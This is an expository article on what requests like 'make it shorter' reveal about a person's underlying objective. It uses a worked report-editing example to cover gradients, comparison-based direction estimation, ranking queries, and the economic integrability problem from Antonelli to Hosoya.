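# Inferring unstated goals from requested directions of change

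## What a request for change says and leaves out

In a directional request, a person asks for something to be changed in a certain direction but doesn't say where to stop. Examples are "make it shorter", "turn the heating up" and "spend more on schools". Such a request gives some evidence of which outcomes the person prefers. Economists, psychologists, designers of shopping assistants and, more recently, language model researchers have studied how much it reveals, mostly using different terms.

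Suppose an editor sends a client a 1,000-word report and the client replies "make it shorter". The client may want 900 words because one paragraph rambles, or 200 so that the text fits on a slide, or may think nobody needs the report and want it dropped entirely. The message would be the same in all three cases. An editor who guesses wrong could ruin the report in the first case by cutting it to 200 words, or cut far too little in the third by removing only 100.

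*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of messages about writing ask the chatbot to modify text the user already has, for instance by editing or translating it. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested how well software could guess the next edit that real ChatGPT users would ask for. One fixed guess, "Make it shorter and more concise", matched about 6% of 1,136 requests. The median request was 41 characters long, which leaves little room to say how far the change should go.

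The gap is partly a matter of grammar. The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *The composition of incremental change*, contrasts verbs like "dry" and "empty" with verbs like "widen" and "lengthen". Dryness has a maximum, so "the shirt dried" normally means that the shirt ended up dry. Width has none, so "the canyon widened" has no end point until the speaker adds a measure, and a canyon can widen without becoming wide. Even the measure counts the change and not the result: a canyon that widens 30 kilometres becomes 30 kilometres wider, not 30 kilometres wide. Instructions behave the same way. "Dry the shirt" has a stopping point built in, "lengthen the report" does not, and "lengthen it by 200 words" supplies one. ("Shorten" is a slightly odd case, since length does have a floor at zero, but nobody hears "shorten the report" as "delete it".)

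### States, objectives and gradients

Two numbers are enough to state the problem exactly. Let $L$ be the length of the report in hundreds of words, now 10, and let $T$ be its technical level on a scale from 0 to 10, now 5. A state is a possible pair of these numbers, and the client asks for a change from the current state, $(10, 5)$. Economists commonly represent options in this way, as vectors, or lists with one position for each good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) does the same for texts, with four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Any such list is a drastic simplification, since two reports can share the state $(10, 5)$ even if one of them is entirely wrong.

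An objective is a function that gives each state a number, higher for states the person prefers. Economists usually call it a utility function. Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that the client's objective is

$$U(L, T) = -(L-6)^2 - (T-3)^2.$$

It peaks at $(6, 3)$, a report of 600 words at technical level 3. This is the client's ideal point, the state they most want and where they would ask for no further change. The term comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, and *Comparisons vs. Preferences* illustrates it with coffee. People should tend to agree on which of two cups is sweeter, but each person prefers the cup closest to their own ideal sweetness, so preferences vary. Some objectives have no ideal point because the person always wants more.

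The gradient of the objective at a state gives the direction in which the objective rises fastest there and how fast it rises. In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) picture the objective as a hill and the gradient as an arrow pointing straight uphill from where the person stands. For the client at $(10, 5)$, the gradient is $(-8, -4)$. Both entries are negative, so the objective rises as the report gets shorter or less technical, and it rises twice as fast there per 100 words cut as per technical level dropped.

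Now the request can have a precise reading. A person at state $x$ who asks for a change in direction $v$ is telling the listener that the objective rises along $v$, at least at first:

$$\nabla U(x) \cdot v > 0.$$

Here $\nabla U(x)$ is the gradient and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. "Shorter" is the direction $v = (-1, 0)$, so the client's dot product is $(-8)(-1) + (-4)(0) = 8$, which is positive, as it should be.

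This is a weak condition. A cut of 100 words that also makes the report one level *more* technical has the direction $(-1, 1)$ and a dot product of 4, so it also counts as an improvement by the client's own standards, even though the client wanted the report to be less technical. A change in an attribute the person did not ask to change is a side effect, and the editor who causes one may never hear about it.

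The words "at first" matter even more. If the editor cuts $s$ hundred words without changing the technical level, the client's objective goes from $-20$ to $-20 + 8s - s^2$. Cutting the first 400 words helps, but further cuts gradually undo the gain. At 200 words the client is as badly off as with the original 1,000, and any shorter draft is worse than the original.

A client's marginal preference, meaning which small changes they would welcome from the current state, differs from their global preference, which ranks all possible states. *Don't Overdose Locally Beneficial Changes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with diet. A very overweight person should eat less, but it does not follow that the best intake is 100 kilocalories a day.

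A small step in the requested direction can also make things worse even when a large one would help. *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking about marginal improvements in almost any political dispute, but concedes that it can be worth crossing a low point to reach a higher peak on the far side. Similarly, a client might be content with a full report of 1,000 words, delighted with a 200-word summary, and annoyed by anything in between. If that client says "shorter", they mean the summary, and the inequality above is false for them because the first small cut makes things worse. The inequality therefore depends on an assumption about what people mean when they ask, which is usually safe for small adjustments.

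An objective is identified if the data determine it uniquely, apart from relabellings that make no difference. Adding 100 to every value of $U$, or doubling every value, leaves the client's ranking unchanged, so the results should not count as rival answers. MichaelA and JustinShovelain note that even a complete set of uphill arrows leaves the height of the whole hill undetermined, and that this is harmless. The difference between wanting 900 words and wanting 200 does matter, and a request for "shorter" does not show which the client wants.

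### Four forms of request

People do not always stop at one bare word, and different phrasings constrain the gradient by different amounts.

The least informative requests give only the direction of change in one quality, such as "shorter", "cheaper" or "less technical". At $(10, 5)$, "shorter" shows that the first entry of the gradient is negative but gives no information about the second. Online shopping has long used requests of this form, under the name "critiquing". In an example from *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), a shopper responds to a suggested phone with "cheaper" or "longer battery life", and the system suggests another.

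A system can infer more from a critique than the critique supports. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) reports that designers usually treat a critique as a constraint on everything they show next, so once a traveller has called a plane ticket too expensive, the system won't show any that cost more. This works if the tickets are otherwise alike, but it can fail if the more expensive one is a direct flight, because the traveller only said that the price should be lower with everything else equal.

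*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) shows how little a request for change can say while still giving a direction. "This coffee is too hot for me" gives a direction but no target temperature. A complaint that the temperature is "not quite right" identifies the attribute but not which way to change it, and a score alone identifies neither. The paper compares the first kind of remark to the gradient in numerical optimisation. The comparison is loose, since "too hot" gives only the sign, whereas the paper's numerical tests gave the language models the full derivative, including its size.

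A request for several changes at once is ambiguous. *Conversational Recommendation* (2021) cites "less expensive and lighter" as a typical compound critique. The corresponding request for the report is "shorter and less technical". It might mean that the client would welcome each change alone, in which case both entries of the gradient are negative. Or it might mean only that the client would welcome the two changes together, in which case the sum of the entries is negative, but one of them could be positive. For example, a client who likes the technical detail might give it up in exchange for a shorter report.

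A person can go further and state a preferred mix, the proportions in which to combine the changes. The client with gradient $(-8, -4)$ would say "Take out 200 words for every level you drop" if they wanted the fastest improvement. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (2026), a paper on finding the direction of a gradient from rankings, defines the mix as the gradient $g$ divided by its length, $u = g/\|g\|$, which removes the gradient's size. For this client, $u$ is roughly $(-0.89, -0.45)$.

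The mix of changes in the steepest direction depends on the units, however. If the editor measured length in single words, the same client's gradient would be $(-0.08, -4)$, and the steepest direction would be almost entirely a change in technical level. "Fastest improvement" has a meaning only after someone has decided which steps in each attribute count as equal in size. Here, 100 words counts as equal to one technical level. The sign alone doesn't depend on the units, since "shorter" means the same in any of them.

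"Slightly shorter" gives a degree as well as a direction, and the degree bears directly on where the ideal point lies. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues turned numerical targets into requests by a fixed rule. They put every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, wrote "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and used no modifier for changes in between. If the scale for length ran from 0 to 2,000 words, "slightly shorter" would place the target for the 1,000-word report between 600 and 1,000 words, and plain "shorter" would place it at 600 or below.

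In the experiment, "slightly" indicates that the target is close because the experimenters chose the target first and then the word. Someone who says "slightly shorter" in an office may also mean that the ideal is close, or they may want to see a small change before deciding on the next one. In the second case, the editor can't infer from the word how far away the ideal is. Two people may also have different cut-offs for "slightly".

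The last form needs no adjectives, because the client picks between two nearby versions that the editor prepares. If the client picks version $a$ over version $b$, then $U(a) > U(b)$. When both are close to the current state, this amounts to a positive dot product between the gradient and $a - b$.

How close is close enough depends on the pair. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* exploits a neat fact about mirrored pairs, in which one version departs from the current state by $d$ and the other by exactly $-d$. Suppose the objective near the current state is a constant, plus a slope term $g \cdot d$, plus a remainder that is the same for $d$ and $-d$. Every quadratic objective has this shape, the client's included. Subtract one version's value from the other's, and the constant and the remainder cancel:

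$$U(x+d) - U(x-d) = 2\, g \cdot d.$$

The client's choice then gives the sign of the slope along $d$ however large $d$ is. Offered a version of 100 words or one of 1,900, they pick the 100-word version, which correctly indicates that the objective rises towards shorter reports. Offered 100 words or the original 1,000, they keep the original, and an editor could wrongly conclude that they don't want the report shortened. For objectives without the symmetry, the cancellation is only approximate, so the versions have to be near each other again.

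### Three things one might want to recover

What the editor should make of all this depends on what the editor is trying to find out.

The most modest aim is a good next step, a change that leaves the client better off than now. The request is almost enough to find one, since the editor can move in the direction the client gave without going too far. If the client will look at every draft, the editor may never need more. The phone shopper and the recommender work this way, repeating the process until the shopper finds something satisfactory or gives up.

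An editor who has only one try needs to know the ideal point, or something near it. In the example that point is two numbers, 6 and 3, and the editor can't get either from "shorter". In practice people guess. The economist Robin Hanson observes in the blog post *Small Change Good, Big Change Bad?* that we rarely think the present value of anything is exactly optimal, yet usually think the optimum is not terribly far away. An editor who hears "shorter" and aims for 800 words rather than zero is relying on a similar belief. That belief is sensible for a report that somebody commissioned. But it comes from the editor's experience of clients and reports, so the editor would also have aimed for 800 words if the same message had come from the client who wanted no report.

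The whole ranking is the most demanding target to infer, and it matters when the ideal is out of reach. Take two clients who both have their ideal point at $(6, 3)$. The first weights the length term in the objective four times as heavily as the technical term, and the second does the reverse. Both would ask for a draft at $(10, 5)$ to be shorter and less technical. Suppose the editor can manage only a 600-word version at level 5 or an 800-word version at level 3. The first client scores these at $-4$ and $-16$ and prefers the 600-word version, while the second scores them at $-16$ and $-4$ and prefers the 800-word version. An editor who knew only the ideal point could not tell which version either client would prefer.

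Choosing a good next step, finding the ideal point and ranking all states require increasing amounts of information. The full ranking gives the ideal point, which is the state at the top, and moving towards the ideal point is usually a good next step. Neither inference works in reverse. A next step requires only one sign, while the ideal point requires one number for each attribute. To rank all states, even if the objective is assumed to be quadratic, the editor must also learn how much each attribute matters and how each pair of attributes interacts. That takes 4 numbers in total for two attributes and 64 for ten. Without the quadratic assumption, no fixed number is enough. The request "shorter" supplies the one sign, but further requests made from the same 1,000-word draft cannot supply the rest on their own, however many there are.

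## What requests from one starting point can establish

An editor who keeps asking a client about small changes to the same 1,000-word draft can, with enough answers, work out the direction in which the client's objective rises fastest, but not how steeply it rises. The answers also reveal almost nothing about very different drafts.

### From a half-space to a direction

Each candidate for the client's gradient can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. "Shorter" means that the gradient has a positive dot product with $(-1, 0)$, so only the arrows on one side of a line through the origin remain. They form a half-plane, or a half-space if there are more than two attributes. If the client also asks for "less technical", the editor can discard half of these arrows. The remaining quarter is a cone, meaning a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Each further answer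 can cut the cone along another line through the origin.

The length of an arrow never matters in these tests, so with two attributes the editor only has to find one angle. The angle is 0° if the client cares only about making the report shorter and 90° if they care only about making it less technical. For the client's gradient, $(-8, -4)$, it is about 26.6°. To narrow the range from 0° to 90°, the editor has to propose trades, such as adding a few words to make the text less technical. In the table below, the editor always picks the rate of exchange that splits the remaining range in half.

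| Proposed small change | Client's answer | Angles still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | Yes | −90° to 90° |
| Less technical | Yes | 0° to 90° |
| 100 extra words per level dropped | No | 0° to 45° |
| 41 extra words per level dropped | Yes | 22.5° to 45° |
| 67 extra words per level dropped | No | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| 53 extra words per level dropped | No | 22.5° to 28.1° |
| 47 extra words per level dropped | Yes | 25.3° to 28.1° |
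| 50.3 extra words per level dropped | No | 25.3° to 26.7° |

After $k$ answers the range is $360/2^k$ degrees wide, and the midpoint is off by at most $180/2^k$. To get within $\varepsilon$ degrees, the editor therefore needs $\log_2(180/\varepsilon)$ answers, rounded up. That is 8 answers for one degree and 11 for a tenth of a degree.

The client's answers switch from yes to no at 50 extra words per technical level. Economists call this rate the marginal rate of substitution, meaning how much of one thing a person would give up for a little more of another at a given state. Unlike the angle, this rate doesn't depend on counting 100 words as equal to one technical level.

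The method is this quick only because the editor chooses each question after hearing the last answer. If the editor had to send all the questions at once, $n$ questions would correspond to $n$ lines through the origin, which divide the circle into at most $2n$ arcs. Getting within one degree would then take 90 questions instead of 8.

The changes also have to be small. If the editor produces a draft that is one level less technical and 47 words longer, it scores about −21 on the client's objective, against −20 for the current draft, and the client turns it down. A tenth of that change would get the "yes" in the table, though the client may not notice a difference of about five words. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule. If the gradient can't change faster than some known rate, a comparison gives the correct sign of the slope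 unless the slope is close to zero, and the range of slopes whose sign is uncertain shrinks in proportion to the step.

With $n$ attributes, the gradient's direction consists of $n-1$ such rates plus the signs. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, describe an earlier method that shrinks the cone one cut at a time and needs a number of answers that grows with the square of the number of attributes. Tao and colleagues need fewer because they first get a rough direction. They ask about $n$ random perpendicular changes, keep each change or its reverse, whichever is preferred, and add these up. They then find the rate of exchange between this sum and each remaining direction by repeated halving, much as in the table. The number of answers grows in proportion to $n \log(1/\varepsilon)$, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than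 a constant factor. In their numerical tests, finding the direction took about 85 comparisons for 10 attributes and about 925 for 100. Making the target accuracy twenty times finer raised the number for 100 attributes only to about 1,320.

All this assumes that the client never makes a mistake. One wrong answer in the table would permanently confine the editor to the wrong half of the range. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) describes a method that tolerates errors better. It compares the current state with random states around it and picks the gradient that agrees best with the answers overall. This method assumes instead that only a few of the attributes matter much.

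Perfect answers to every possible question would determine the gradient's direction but not its length. If $u$ and $u'$ are two different directions, both of length 1, a change along $u - u'$ distinguishes them, because it has a positive dot product with $u$ and a negative one with $u'$. But no question can distinguish $(-8, -4)$ from $(-800, -400)$, because their dot products with any change $v$ have the same sign. The direction is enough for some purposes. For example, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) searches for an optimum using only gradient directions.

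### Ranking several drafts at once

Eight rounds of questions may be too many for a client who replies once a day. The editor could instead send a batch of drafts and ask the client to rank them. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* shows when a ranking reveals more than comparing the same drafts in pairs.

The drafts come in mirrored pairs, all at the same distance from the current state and in directions chosen at random. As before, the paper assumes a symmetric remainder, which cancels when the client compares the two drafts in a pair. Comparing drafts from different pairs is harder, because the pairs can have different remainders.

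Suppose the editor sends four drafts, which are 100 words shorter, 100 words longer, one level less technical and one level more technical. The client's objective gives them −13, −29, −17 and −25. The comparisons within pairs show only that the client wants the report shorter and less technical, which leaves angles from 0° to 90°. But the ranking also shows that "shorter" beats "less technical" and that "longer" loses to "more technical". If the remainder explained one of these results by favouring the length drafts, it would work against the other. Write $s_L$ and $s_T$ for the gains in slope from a shorter and a less technical draft, and $e_L$ and $e_T$ for the two remainders. Then the two comparisons give

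$$s_L + e_L > s_T + e_T \quad\text{and}\quad -s_L + e_L < -s_T + e_T.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first leaves $s_L > s_T$. The editor has ruled out every angle above 45° without knowing either remainder.

This doesn't always work. A client could have the same gradient but be so particular about length that the remainder for a 100-word change is −10 instead of −1. The "less technical" draft would then beat the "shorter" one, and "more technical" would beat "longer". That ranking could mean that the client cares more about the technical level, or that 100 words is too big a step. It is consistent with both, so it adds no information beyond the signs.

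The ranking is informative when relative shell variation is small. The paper uses this term for how much the remainder varies between directions at the chosen distance, divided by the distance times the length of the gradient. Strong curvature therefore doesn't distort the ranking if it is equally strong in all directions. For the original client, relative shell variation is zero because the remainder is −1 in every direction. For the particular client, it is about 1, but it would fall to about 0.1 if the editor changed only 10 words or a tenth of a level, and the ranking would become informative again.

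When the variation is small enough, a single ranking needs roughly $d + \sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ drafts to find a direction in $d$ dimensions to within $\varepsilon$ radians, ignoring constants and logarithms. Signs alone need a number of drafts proportional to $d/\varepsilon$. For 10,000 dimensions and an error of 0.0001 radians, these formulas give 20,000 drafts for a ranking and 100 million for signs. The limit on variation is strict, because it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. If nothing limits how strongly the objective curves relative to its slope, the paper proves that complete rankings save at most a constant factor over signs, even when the editor can send several batches.

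The simulations show the same decline. They covered 384 combinations of objective and batch size, in 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. With a variation of up to 0.01, rankings provably narrowed the direction further than signs did in all 384. That number fell to 341 at a variation of 1, 31 at 100 and zero at 10,000.

The symmetry assumption can also fail, and then the method may rule out the right answer. In tests on two real datasets where the remainder was not symmetric, the basic method excluded the true gradient in 13 of 256 conditions. A version that allowed for a known amount of asymmetry kept it in all 256. But the rankings alone don't determine how much asymmetry to allow. If all the drafts lie the same distance from the starting point, a suitable cubic term produces exactly the same scores as a tilted gradient. The tests also used computed functions instead of people, so they don't show how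 well a client could rank dozens of similar drafts.

### Different objectives, same answers

Suppose the editor has the exact direction, from whatever source. Two clients, Ana and Ben, are looking at the 1,000-word report at technical level 5. Ana's objective is $-2L + T$, and Ben's is $-(L-8)^2 - (T-6)^2$. At $(10, 5)$ their gradients are

$$(-2,\ 1) \quad\text{and}\quad (-4,\ 2).$$

These point the same way. Both clients ask for a shorter and more technical report, and both would accept up to 50 extra words for each level gained. They give the same answer about every sufficiently small change, except for trades at exactly that rate.

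Ana and Ben now choose between a 200-word report and an 800-word report, both at level 5. Ana's objective gives these scores of 1 and −11, so she takes the 200-word report. Ben's gives −37 and −1, so he takes the 800-word report. Ben's ideal report has 800 words at level 6, whereas Ana has no ideal point and would keep cutting words until none were left.

Knowing the size of the gradient as well wouldn't help. Doubling Ana's objective changes none of her choices but makes her gradient $(-4, 2)$, the same as Ben's.

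We can build a pair like this from any objective $U$ by adding any function $h$ that is zero within some distance of the current state. Then $U + h$ equals $U$ throughout that neighbourhood, so it has the same gradient there and leads to the same answer about every change that stays inside. Beyond that distance, $h$ can take any values.

The original client's objective, which peaks at 600 words and level 3, shows how much room this leaves. Let $c = (2, 5)$, a 200-word report at the present technical level, and define

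$$b(x) = \exp\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 - \|x-c\|^2}\right) \text{ when } \|x-c\| < 1, \qquad b(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is a smooth bump with height 1 at $c$ that falls to 0 at a distance of 1 or more. The original objective is −20 at $c$ and never exceeds 0. Under the new objective $U + 25b$, the 200-word report scores 5 and beats everything the client used to prefer. A client who needs the text to fit on a slide could have this objective. But $U$ and $U + 25b$ are equal for every report of 300 words or more, so an editor could ask for any number of comparisons between those reports without finding out about the slide.

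Optimisation theorists call a source of information with this limit "local". Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, define a source as local if two functions that agree near a point always produce the same answers at that point, or answers with the same probabilities if there are random errors. They trace the study of such limits to Nemirovski and Yudin in the 1970s, who took the record of a method's questions and answers and built a function that fitted the record but on which the method failed. *Stable Movement for Nondual Lipschitz Convex Optimization* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition to prove what algorithms cannot do.

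### What would restore the missing information

The editor doesn't know how strongly the client feels, how distant drafts compare, where to stop, or how the objective curves, and filling each gap requires a different addition.

Comparisons don't show how strongly a client prefers one draft to another, even if the client compares drafts from all over the range. Scheinberg and Xiong illustrate this with three functions of the distance $r$ from an ideal point, where lower values are better: $r$, $\log(r+1)$, and a function that follows $\log(r+1)$ up to a distance of 1 and then jumps to $r$. All three lead to the same choice between any two states, because the one nearer the ideal point is always preferred. This doesn't matter if the editor only wants to rank drafts for one client, but it does if two clients want the same afternoon of the editor's time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note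 in *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* that comparisons cannot in general show whether the gradient is nearly zero. The editor therefore can't use them to tell a client who is almost satisfied from one who is desperate for changes.

Comparison with a known amount can help establish the size of the slope. Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014), in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, study how to reconstruct a list of numbers from the signs of weighted sums. The signs alone don't indicate the overall size of the numbers, but adding known amounts to the sums before taking the signs makes the size recoverable. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) calls this technique dithering. An editor could do something similar by asking, "Would you pay £20 to have 100 words cut?" This compares the slope with a price instead of with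 zero. If an extra pound is always worth the same to the client, asking the question at a series of prices gives the slope in pounds.

Response times may also help show how strong a preference is. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), people who strongly prefer to skip a product tend to do so quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times to estimate the strength of a preference, using a psychological model of how people reach decisions. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's, and a client may take a long time to answer only because the drafts are long.

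To compare distant states, the editor needs an assumption about the objective's shape. If the editor knows that the objective is linear, like Ana's, the direction of the gradient gives the entire ranking. But linearity is a poor assumption for a client who wants a report, because a linear objective that favors shorter reports favors cutting all the way to zero words. A weaker assumption, which both Ana's and Ben's objectives satisfy, is that the objective is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. Then every state $y$ with $g \cdot (y - x) < 0$ is worse than the current state $x$, however far away it is. For the original client, a report of 1,400 words at level 4 has a dot product of $(-8)(4) + (-4)(-1) = -28$, so the editor can reject it without asking. But the assumption doesn't rank the drafts with a positive dot product, and the ideal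 point must be in that region.

To find the stopping point, the editor needs to know the shape of the objective more exactly, and usually the size of the gradient as well. Raginsky and Rakhlin give the example of minimising $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$ for an unknown $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The slope at $x = 0$ is $-\theta$, so one exact measurement of the slope there locates the minimum. The reply "higher" alone would be the same for every $\theta$ above zero. Likewise, an editor who knew that the original client weighted both attributes equally in a quadratic objective could infer from the gradient's direction that the ideal point lies on the line from $(10, 5)$ through $(8, 4)$ and $(6, 3)$, but not how far along it.

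When a request gives the direction of a change but not its size, asking the client to compare the present draft with a very different one can make up for the missing size. At a fixed technical level, a quadratic objective is symmetrical about its best length. If the client says that 200 words would be exactly as good as the present 1,000, the best length at this technical level is 600, halfway between them.

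Estimating curvature requires answers from neighbouring states as well as the current one. Wang and colleagues estimate it from how the gradient's direction differs between a state and points on either side. In the editor's case, this would show whether the client's rate of 50 words per level changes as the report gets shorter. But some of the curvature depends on which numbers the objective assigns to the states. Replacing $U$ with $e^U$ changes how sharply the objective bends along its gradient but leaves every choice the same, so no set of comparisons can determine that part.

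## When directions at different states fit one objective

Questions about one draft can determine at most one direction. Suppose instead that the editor could show the client every possible draft and learn which small changes the client would welcome from each. The answers would form a direction field, a rule that gives the client's preferred direction of change at every state. This is the full set of uphill arrows that MichaelA and JustinShovelain pictured, except that nobody knows how long the arrows are. Even then, there may be no single objective behind them. Economists call it the integrability problem to find out whether there is one and, if so, to rebuild it. (How many answers an editor would need to approximate the field is a separate matter.)

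### Joining up the rates of exchange

Take a report with $x$ pages of charts and $y$ pages of worked examples. Suppose that at every draft the client would give up examples for charts at a rate of $2y/x$ pages per page. Only the ratio matters, so we can write the field as $g = (2y, x)$. To find drafts the client likes exactly as much as the present one, the editor adds a sliver of charts, removes examples at the client's own rate, and repeats with the new rate:

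$$\frac{dy}{dx} = -\frac{2y}{x}.$$

The solutions are curves along which $x^2y$ is constant. For a draft with 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples, the constant is 4, so the client should be equally happy with 1 page of charts and 4 of examples. Every draft lies on exactly one curve, and curves with higher values of $x^2y$ are better, so the objective $U = x^2y$ fits the field. Its gradient is $(2xy, x^2)$, which is $g$ multiplied by $x$ and so points the same way.

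As Suda (2007) explains in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, an equation like this always has a solution for two goods if the rates vary smoothly, but with three or more goods it generally has none. G. B. Antonelli first formulated the problem in a monograph of 1886, which also gave the condition for a solution. Write $c_{jk}$ for the difference $\partial g_j/\partial x_k - \partial g_k/\partial x_j$, which compares how the value of each of two goods responds to the amount of the other. For every three goods $i$, $j$ and $k$, the field must satisfy

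$$g_i\,c_{jk} + g_j\,c_{ki} + g_k\,c_{ij} = 0.$$

In 1892, the economist Vilfredo Pareto gave a stricter condition for this problem, even for two goods. The historians George Stigler and John Chipman considered this a mistake, but Suda argues that Pareto was asking a different question. Pareto believed at the time that marginal utilities had definite sizes, and he wanted to add them up into a total. The total makes sense only if it doesn't depend on the route, which requires $\partial g_i/\partial x_j = \partial g_j/\partial x_i$ for every pair of goods.

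The field $(2y, x)$ fails Pareto's condition. When the editor goes from one page of each to two, the client gains 4 if the charts are added first and 5 if the examples are. The ranking is still consistent, since $x^2y$ rises from 1 to 8 in either order. In a later part of the same series, Pareto correctly stated that a ranking of two goods needs no condition. The editor can learn only the direction of the gradient from comparisons, not its length, and so can only use the weaker condition.

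In practice, economists infer the field from a shopper's purchases rather than asking about every possible basket. If a shopper chooses a basket at given prices, their own rates of exchange at that basket should match the prices. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (Hosoya, 2024) works directly from the demand function, which gives a shopper's purchases at each price and income. If there is a limit on how fast this function changes, purchases determine a unique ranking of the baskets the shopper might buy, under a technical continuity condition. The limit is needed because Andreu Mas-Colell found a continuous demand function in 1977 that fits two different rankings.

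### From surfaces to cycles

The mathematician Vito Volterra criticised Pareto's treatment of integrability in a 1906 review. Pareto then tried to do without Antonelli's condition, arguing that it concerned the order in which people consume things. The disagreement lasted for decades. In their joint 1934 paper, John Hicks favoured the integrable case and R. G. D. Allen the non-integrable one, according to Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*.

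Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen objected even to the cases that pass. His *The Pure Theory of Consumers Behavior* (1936) distinguished indifference surfaces from integral surfaces, which are formed by joining tiny neutral steps. A client might be indifferent about each small exchange between a chart-heavy draft and an example-heavy one, and still prefer one of the two when they are side by side. The surfaces coincide only if preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$. *Two faces of the same Georgescu-Roegen* (Oliveira and Portella, 2017) quotes his later image, in which a person in ordinary choice theory is like a bird that surveys the ground and dives at the best spot, while a person who chooses directions is like a worm that picks one and crawls along it. He thought the worm might be the more realistic description.

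Antonelli's equation is hard to interpret as a claim about behaviour. In 1946, Jean Ville replaced it with a condition that is easy to picture: a person should never be able to follow a path on which every step is an improvement and end up back at the start. Gardes and Garrouste (2004), in *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, credit Ville with a one-page general proof of integrability that preceded Hendrik Houthakker's better-known proof but went largely unnoticed. An English version appeared as *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function* (Ville and Newman, 1951).

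In 1950, Paul Samuelson explained why such a loop would be a problem. Suppose a consumer is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, between $y$ and $z$, and between $z$ and a smaller version of $x$. The consumer then has no reason to refuse three trades that together leave them with less of everything. Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated".

*Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* (Hurwicz and Richter, 1979) proved that the ban on cycles is equivalent to Antonelli's condition. It also showed that the ban doesn't rule out every kind of inconsistency, so a second condition is needed.

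### Hosoya's two axioms

*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) separates the two conditions. The vector $x$ lists the consumer's amounts of $n$ goods, all positive. The vector $g(x)$ gives the consumer's subjective value for each good, given what they have now. Its entries are never negative and never all zero, so having more of a good is never worse. The entries also cannot change arbitrarily fast as $x$ changes. The ratio of two entries is the marginal rate of substitution between those goods. A small change in direction $v$ is an improvement if $g(x)\cdot v > 0$, as for the client in the earlier examples.

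The consumer has a budget, faces fixed prices, and stops trading when they have spent the whole budget and their own rates of exchange equal the prices. The model so far has no objective. Hosoya presents it as a mathematical version of consumer theory before the 1870s, when economists began to assume that people maximise utility, and asks what that assumption added.

One addition is the weak weak axiom. For any two states $x$ and $y$,

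$$g(x)\cdot(x-y) > 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad g(y)\cdot(x-y) > 0.$$

In words, if a person at $x$ wants to move further in the direction from $y$ to $x$, they would also have wanted to move in that direction at $y$. The client who would be content with a full report or delighted with a summary, but annoyed by anything in between, violates this condition because they want the text shorter when it is close to a summary and longer when it is close to a full report.

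The other addition is Ville's axiom, which rules out any closed path $x(t)$ with $g(x(t))\cdot\dot{x}(t) > 0$ at every point, where $\dot{x}(t)$ is the velocity along the path. Hosoya's Theorem 1 gives the consequences of each addition.

| Axioms satisfied | What follows |
|---|---|
| Weak weak axiom | At a stopping point, no affordable state beats the current one, according to some way of comparing pairs. The comparisons may be circular. |
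| Ville's axiom | Some objective rises in every direction that $g$ counts as an improvement. A stopping point may not be its highest affordable state. |
| Both | The objective is quasi-concave, and people stop exactly where it is highest within the budget. |

A client with $g(x) = x$ shows why Ville's axiom isn't enough. The more charts there are, the more this client wants charts, and likewise for examples. The field is the gradient of the objective $\frac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, so no improving path can return to its start. Suppose a page of either costs 1 and the budget is 2. The client's rates match the prices at one page of each, so the client stops there, with a score of 1. This is the lowest score of any mix that spends the whole budget. For example, a draft with 1.9 pages of charts and 0.1 of examples costs the same and scores 1.81.

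A slightly stronger version, the weak axiom, also covers the case where $g(x)\cdot(x-y)$ is zero and $x$ and $y$ differ. It guarantees at most one stopping point for any prices and budget. Hosoya cites a field with three goods that David Gale found in 1960. This field satisfies the weak axiom but violates Ville's, so neither of the two main axioms implies the other.

To build the objective, Hosoya compares every state with a fixed state $v$. Take the flat plane through $x$, $v$ and the origin, start at $x$, and move within the plane so that every step is neutral:

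$$\dot{y} = (g(y)\cdot x)\,v - (g(y)\cdot v)\,x, \qquad y(0) = x.$$

The dot product of $g(y)$ with the right-hand side is zero, so the person neither gains nor loses along the path. The path reaches a multiple of $v$, say $av$, and $a$ becomes the score of $x$. In the example with $g = (2y, x)$, let $v$ be one page of each. Starting from 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples, the path keeps $x^2y$ at 4 and reaches the point where both amounts are $\sqrt[3]{4}$. The draft is therefore as good as one with about 1.59 pages of each.

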